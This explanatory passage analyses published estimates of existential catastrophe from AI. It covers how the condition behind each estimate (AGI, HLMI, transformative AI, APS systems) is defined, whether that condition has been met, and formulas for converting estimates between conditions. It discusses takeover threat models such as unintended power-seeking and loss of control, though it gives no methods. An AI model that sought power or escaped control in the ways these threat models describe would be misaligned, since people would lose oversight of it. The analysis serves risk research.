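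Employment figures can't establish whether HLMI or FAOL has occurred, because both concern what machines could do, not whom employers hire. Even mass unemployment wouldn't prove that either had occurred, since employers could replace most workers without being able to replace all of them.

### The dispute over AGI

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI.

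*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, concludes that Astra meets a definition the company published 13 months earlier. That definition requires AI to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. It is much easier to meet than the definitions behind published risk estimates, which require AI to do most cognitive work or nearly all valuable tasks.

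Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from skill. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas thinks early language models already counted as AGI because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even though they did many of them badly. On this view, AGI had arrived by 2023, and a risk estimate conditional on AGI should now be the same as an unconditional one.

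Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use much less computing power than current AI. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, said he works faster with Astra but sees no creative spark in it. Their objections might remain even if AI could do every office job, so their threshold differs from those based on the work AI can do.

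Several commentators place current AI just short of AGI. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI", partly because nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a Google DeepMind scale on which "competent AGI" beats the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. In their 2025 update, before Astra existed, the scale's creators put AI only at the "emerging" level below that.

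Whether the condition behind a risk estimate has been met depends on the definition the estimators used. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy included physical jobs or an equally profound transformation, and neither has arrived. LEAP excludes physical work but requires AI to match a 90th-percentile professional. Models that fall short of Epoch's standard for its own employees almost certainly don't meet that requirement. FutureSearch's condition, which covers only cognitive labor, is the closest to being met and the hardest to judge.

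Huang's statement therefore doesn't turn the Future Fund's 15% into an unconditional estimate. But if a bet's terms said only "if AGI arrives", one side could cite his statement to demand settlement today while the other insisted that the condition hadn't been met, and nobody would have the authority to decide.

### Transformation and the speed of AI research

World economic growth is far below the 15% a year that the XPT's follow-up survey used to define transformative AI, let alone the 20% to 30% in Cotra's definition. Hong, Burnham and Bye observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to grade. Karnofsky's rough definition is also unmet. Historians might eventually decide that a new industrial revolution began in 2026, but nobody can confirm that yet.

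Cotra's definition requires only that AI be "capable of causing" the faster growth, which is harder to rule out. The best evidence that AI is approaching this point comes from AI research itself, where METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies a much larger boost to researchers:

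1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, their improvement has to accelerate by a factor of two to three for progress as a whole to double.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
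3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much as before.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which fits this estimate, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The doubling is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

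Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compares the length of tasks that benchmark trends predict AI can finish with internal data from two companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted tasks are 33 times as long as those AI finishes at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it finishes at Google.

People can disagree about whether an event has happened even when its definition includes a number. Anthropic meets its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company already has.

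Even if Cotra is right, Anthropic's threshold is much lower than Karnofsky's PASTA, which requires AI to automate essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. A company whose staff still choose the research questions doesn't have PASTA, however much faster they work.

### Whether APS systems are already possible

Carlsmith's condition is the most likely of the five to have been met already, because an APS system needs only agentic planning, strategic awareness, and advanced capability at some tasks that bring power. It doesn't have to be good at most jobs.

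Carlsmith gives scientific research as an example of a task that brings power. Mowshowitz credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics, and an AI produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A skeptic could reply that research also involves choosing good questions, which METR's tests suggest AI does less well.

Astra can also plan in unfamiliar surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments without instructions, in which an AI must work out the goal, model how the environment behaves and plan its actions. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

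Strategic awareness is harder to establish. A current language model can explain what might happen if it had more computing power or if people tried to turn it off. Carlsmith's definition also requires the AI to use this knowledge to plan for its own objectives, and researchers disagree about whether today's models have objectives in that sense.

Carlsmith's first premise doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns only whether people could build APS systems. The evidence from mathematics and planning makes the premise much more likely than the 65% he gave it in 2021. Someone who now considers it certain could use his original 8% conditional estimate instead of the overall 5%. But he chose the other probabilities assuming that APS systems might become feasible at any time up to 2070. If they became feasible by 2026, people have had much less time to learn how to control them than in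 most of the futures he averaged over, so his 40% for the alignment premise may now be too low.

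## Converting estimates to a shared event

Two estimates that assume different events become comparable only after someone restates one of them so that both assume the same event. This usually takes probabilities that the estimators didn't publish, so the result is nearly always a range. The work has five steps:

1. Write down the event each estimate assumes, any dates, the route to catastrophe and the outcome.
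2. Choose a target event, ideally one that somebody has already forecast in the same words.
3. Look for the missing probabilities, preferably from the same forecasters.
4. Convert using the published numbers alone, then add assumptions one at a time.
5. Report the range, and name the missing input that widens it most.

People make mistakes even at the first step. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as writing that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A week later, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reported Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

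### The limits when a number is missing

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% risk of catastrophe given AGI and a 50% chance of full automation of labor given AGI, and that full automation never happens without AGI. Out of 100 futures with AGI, 10 end in catastrophe and 50 reach full automation. The risk given full automation could then be anywhere from 0%, if none of the catastrophes happen in those 50 futures, to 20%, if all of them do.

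The general rule comes from the law of total probability. As before, E1 is the looser of two nested events and E2 the stricter. Solving for the risk given E2 produces:

P(D|E2) = [P(D|E1) − P(D|E1 and not E2) P(not E2|E1)] / P(E2|E1)

If we know only P(D|E1) and P(E2|E1), the missing number is P(D|E1 and not E2), the risk in futures that stop short of the stricter event. It has to lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible answer and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

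[P(D|E1) − P(not E2|E1)] / P(E2|E1) ≤ P(D|E2) ≤ P(D|E1) / P(E2|E1)

A negative lower limit becomes zero, and an upper limit above 100% becomes 100%. In the example, the lower limit is negative, at (10% − 50%) / 50%. It rises above zero only when catastrophes outnumber the futures without full automation. If the forecaster gave full automation a 95% chance, only 5 of the 100 futures would lack it, so at least 5 of the 10 catastrophes would have to happen in the other 95. The range would shrink to between 5.3% and 10.5%.

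The AI Impacts survey supplies both numbers for one real case. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans after HLMI arrived. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within 30. The median risk of an extremely bad outcome given HLMI was 5%. The risk given HLMI and vastly better AI within 30 years could therefore be anything from 0% to 8.3%. If AI has to become vastly better within two years, the range is 0% to 50%. The less likely the stricter event is, the less an estimate for the looser one reveals about it. (With group medians, such limits are approximate.)

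Converting from the stricter event to the looser one works the same way:

P(D|E2) P(E2|E1) ≤ P(D|E1) ≤ P(D|E2) P(E2|E1) + P(not E2|E1)

If a forecaster gives a 20% risk of catastrophe given full automation, and a 50% chance of full automation given AGI, their estimate of the risk given AGI could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

The limits on the unconditional probability are a special case in which the looser event is certain:

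P(D|E) P(E) ≤ P(D) ≤ P(D|E) P(E) + P(not E)

The forecaster who imagined 100 futures at the start of this reference gave a 20% risk given the event and a 60% chance of the event. From those two numbers alone, the overall risk could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. The width of this range always equals the chance that the event doesn't happen, which here is 40%. The forecaster's actual figure was 14%, near the bottom, because few catastrophes happened without the event.

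Going the other way, from an overall risk to a conditional one, the limits are:

[P(D) − P(not E)] / P(E) ≤ P(D|E) ≤ P(D) / P(E)

Assuming that futures without the event are no more dangerous than futures with it often narrows this range a great deal, because P(D|E) then can't be lower than P(D). The follow-up survey to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a rough check, because the same people gave all three numbers. The AI experts' 2% risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and 20% chance of AGI by 2070 imply a conditional risk between 2% and 10%, and they answered 6%. The superforecasters' numbers imply between 0.2% and 1.7%, and they answered 1%. This is a weak test, since answers could easily fall within such wide ranges, and pre-emption would make the assumption false.

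When neither event implies the other, as with AGI and APS systems, we have to convert through the overall risk. Suppose the first event has a 60% chance and the risk given that event is 20%, and we want the risk given a second event with a 50% chance. The overall risk is between 12% and 52%, and the risk given the second event could be anything from 0% to 100%. We can't narrow that last range without knowing more about how much the events overlap or how dangerous the futures outside the overlap are.

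### The main figures side by side

Seven of the figures in the table below, including Hubinger's, have no stated conditioning event. Another of the seven is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. A third comes from a February 2026 survey of people invited to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety. Fifty-nine invitees gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

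| Who answered | Event assumed | Catastrophe by | Route | Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: 2,704 AI researchers | HLMI at any date | No deadline | Any effect of HLMI | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | 5% |
| The same survey: 1,321 AI researchers | None | No deadline | AI advances | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | None | 2070 | Unintended power-seeking | Existential catastrophe | 5%, later over 10% |
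| Carlsmith, 2021 | APS systems feasible by 2070 | 2070 | Unintended power-seeking | Existential catastrophe | 8% |
| Beckstead, 2022 | AGI by 2070 | No deadline | Loss of control | Extinction or drastic loss of potential | 15% |
| Open Philanthropy's judges, 2023 | AGI by 2070 | No deadline | Loss of control | Existential catastrophe | About 5% to 50% |
| XPT follow-up: AI experts | AGI by 2070 | 2100 | None stated | Extinction | 6% |
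| XPT follow-up: superforecasters | AGI by 2070 | 2100 | None stated | Extinction | 1% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, 2023 | AGI by 2070 | 2200 | Loss of control | Extinction or drastic loss of potential | 6% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: 11 concerned participants | None | 2100 | AI | Extinction or lasting collapse | 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: 11 skeptics | None | 2100 | AI | Extinction or lasting collapse | 0.12% |
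| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts, 2026 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2100 | AI | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2% |
| The same experts | Rapid progress to 2030 | 2100 | AI | Over 10% of people die within five years | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | None | About 2120 | Unaligned AI | Existential catastrophe | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | None | 2100 | None stated | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |
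| Hubinger, 2026 | None | 2036 | AI | Death of all humans | Over 10% |

Group figures are medians.

The formulas convert estimates between conditioning events, but not between routes to catastrophe or between outcomes. We can say only that a broader outcome is at least as likely as a narrower one it includes. A safety leader who gave the 25% estimate could therefore put extinction alone anywhere from 0% to 25%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

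The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI either. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technological advancement, such as nuclear war. AI's share of the 25% could be anything up to all of it.

### Three conversions to AGI

The target event here is AGI by 2070, as defined in the safety leaders' survey. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and used the AI Impacts wording that machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. HLMI and full automation of labor are both stricter because they allow no exceptions.

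The safety leaders gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, but not its probability by 2070. Their median date was 2033 and the latest was 2045, so they all thought AGI by 2070 was more likely than not, and probably most thought it very likely. If a typical respondent gives AGI by 2070 a 98% chance, the 25% overall risk becomes 23% to 26% given AGI. If the respondent gives it only 75%, the range widens to 0% to 33%.

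In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord split his 10% estimate into about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and an 80% chance that we survive that transition in charge of our future, which makes the conditional risk 20%. His book describes the event as AI that outperforms humans at almost every task, which is close to the target of AGI by 2070, but his deadline is about 50 years later. Converting the 20% therefore requires the probability that AGI arrives before 2070, given that it arrives by Ord's deadline. If that probability is 50%, the risk given AGI by 2070 is between 0% and 40%. If it is 90%, the risk is between 11% and 22%.

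The AI researchers' 5% is conditional on HLMI, which is stricter than the target event. The survey set no date, so it is simplest to drop the date from the target too and convert to AGI at any time. If HLMI has a 90% chance given AGI, the chance of catastrophe given AGI is between 4.5% and 14.5%. If HLMI has a 50% chance, the range is 2.5% to 52.5%.

In each conversion, some futures meet only the looser condition. For the safety leaders, these are futures without AGI by 2070; for Ord, futures in which AGI arrives later; and for the researchers, futures in which AI never gets from AGI to HLMI. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that these futures are no more dangerous than the ones that meet the stricter condition.

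| Starting figure | Trial value for the missing probability | Limits | Limits if the remaining futures are no more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, 25% | 98% chance of AGI by 2070 | 23% to 26% | 25% to 26% |
| Safety leaders, 25% | 75% chance of AGI by 2070 | 0% to 33% | 25% to 33% |
| Ord, 20% given AGI within the century | 90% of arrivals by 2070 | 11% to 22% | 20% to 22% |
| Ord, 20% given AGI within the century | 50% of arrivals by 2070 | 0% to 40% | 20% to 40% |
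| AI researchers, 5% given HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI given AGI | 4.5% to 14.5% | 4.5% to 5% |
| AI researchers, 5% given HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI given AGI | 2.5% to 52.5% | 2.5% to 5% |

The risk in the remaining futures, where the conditioning event does not happen, widens the range most. In the researchers' case, if those futures are perfectly safe, lowering the chance of HLMI from 90% to 50% only moves the overall estimate from 4.5% to 2.5%. If the chance of HLMI stays at 50%, raising the risk in the remaining futures from 0% to 100% moves the estimate by 50 points. Nobody believes that catastrophe is certain in those futures, but even a 10% risk would bring the estimate to 7.5%, above the 5% that the researchers gave for HLMI itself. None of the three sources published the risk in the remaining futures, though each survey could have measured it with one more question.

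On the last column's assumption, Ord and the typical safety leader could roughly agree on the risk if AGI arrives by 2070, and much of the difference between their published figures of 10% and 25% could come from how likely they think AGI is. Their conditional figures would still be well above Beckstead's 15% and several times the XPT experts' 6%, and no choice of event explains that gap. Some of it is probably due to who answered. The safety leaders' survey came with a warning that people who work on existential risk have mostly already decided that it deserves attention. Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

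### What figures without an event leave open

Ord's split shows how much an overall figure can depend on someone else's forecast. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from Ord's book, cites the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2061. Ord's 50% is more cautious than the survey because it covers an easier standard and about 60 more years. Someone who kept Ord's 20% but read the survey as implying a 75% chance of such AI within the century would put the overall risk at 15% rather than 10%.

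Hubinger gave no such split. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried that AI might soon improve itself until it threatened humanity. He also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He seems to attribute nearly all the risk to systems much more capable than today's. If all of it comes from futures with superintelligence by 2036, then his estimate of more than 10% is the chance of superintelligence by 2036 multiplied by the risk given superintelligence. Neither factor can exceed 100%, so each must be more than 10%.

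The lower bound on Hubinger's conditional risk depends on how likely he thinks superintelligence is by 2036. The bound is 12.5% if he gives it an 80% chance and 40% if he gives it a 25% chance. His estimate of "more than 10%" also has no upper limit. His figure for extinction by 2100 must be above 10% too, since a catastrophe by 2036 is also a catastrophe by 2100, but we can't tell how far above.

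Ord and Hubinger might disagree more about timing than about danger. Wiblin's summary of a more recent interview reports that Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If someone with that view gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and kept Ord's 20% conditional risk, they would put the risk from AGI built in that decade at 6%. To get above 10%, they would need to give AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving in that time and expect any catastrophe to follow quickly.

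Many public figures give estimates that are even harder to convert. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports an estimate of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, with no conditioning event. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, said only that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". To convert this, we would first need his probability of a nuclear holocaust.

### The charge of false precision

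Shendruk objects that these numbers have no data behind them. Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. Shendruk calls an individual's figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that combining many experts' figures just produces another baseless number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the practice "pseudo-quantification". Hinton, discussing his own estimate, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

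*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that more data won't bring people's probabilities of AGI catastrophe together the way it does for asteroid impacts. Time without an impact is evidence of how rare impacts are, and enough of it brings people with different starting beliefs to the same narrow estimate. People who disagree about AGI, however, often start from different ideas of what kind of thing it is.

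Conversion can add false precision, because it divides one guess by another and the result is reported to one decimal place. Ord warned in *The Precipice* that each of the book's estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 10% estimate for AI catastrophe could represent anything from about 3% to 30%. Dividing by a 50% chance of AGI changes that range to about 7% to 60%, and uncertainty about the 50% widens it further.

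Stating the conditions at least shows where people disagree. Carlsmith writes that his main hope is "not to push for a specific number" but to set out the arguments so that people can debate them productively. A reader who sees the two estimates behind Ord's 10% can accept his 50% for how likely such AI is and dispute his 20% for how dangerous it would be, instead of just calling the 10% too high or too low.

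There is more evidence about P(E) than about the chance of extinction given AGI. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked every year, so people can correct P(E) as results come in. No comparable check exists for the chance of extinction given AGI, and Shendruk's objection applies to that number almost fully. Reporting the two numbers separately keeps readers from trusting the second because the first is better supported.

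The limits don't depend on data. Someone who gives a 10% risk of catastrophe given AGI and a 50% chance of full automation given AGI can't consistently give a 30% risk given full automation, wherever the numbers came from. At least one of the three must be wrong, though we can't tell from the contradiction which one. The first two estimates limit the third only to between 0% and 20%, which is a wide range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophe from AI, and urges policymakers to use other tools for handling uncertainty besides asking experts for a probability.

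Some decisions don't need much precision. Ord told 80,000 Hours that someone who put the risk from AI at 2% would not be far from his 10%, because it takes little evidence to move such an uncertain judgment by a factor of five, and the two figures call for similar action. Skeptics could answer that the true figure might be 0.01%, which would call for different action, and converting the estimates can't rule that out. A converted estimate is no more reliable than the guesses behind it, so it needs generous rounding. The 8.3% limit calculated from the AI researchers' answers, for instance, justifies saying only "probably below 10%, if their 5% is right".
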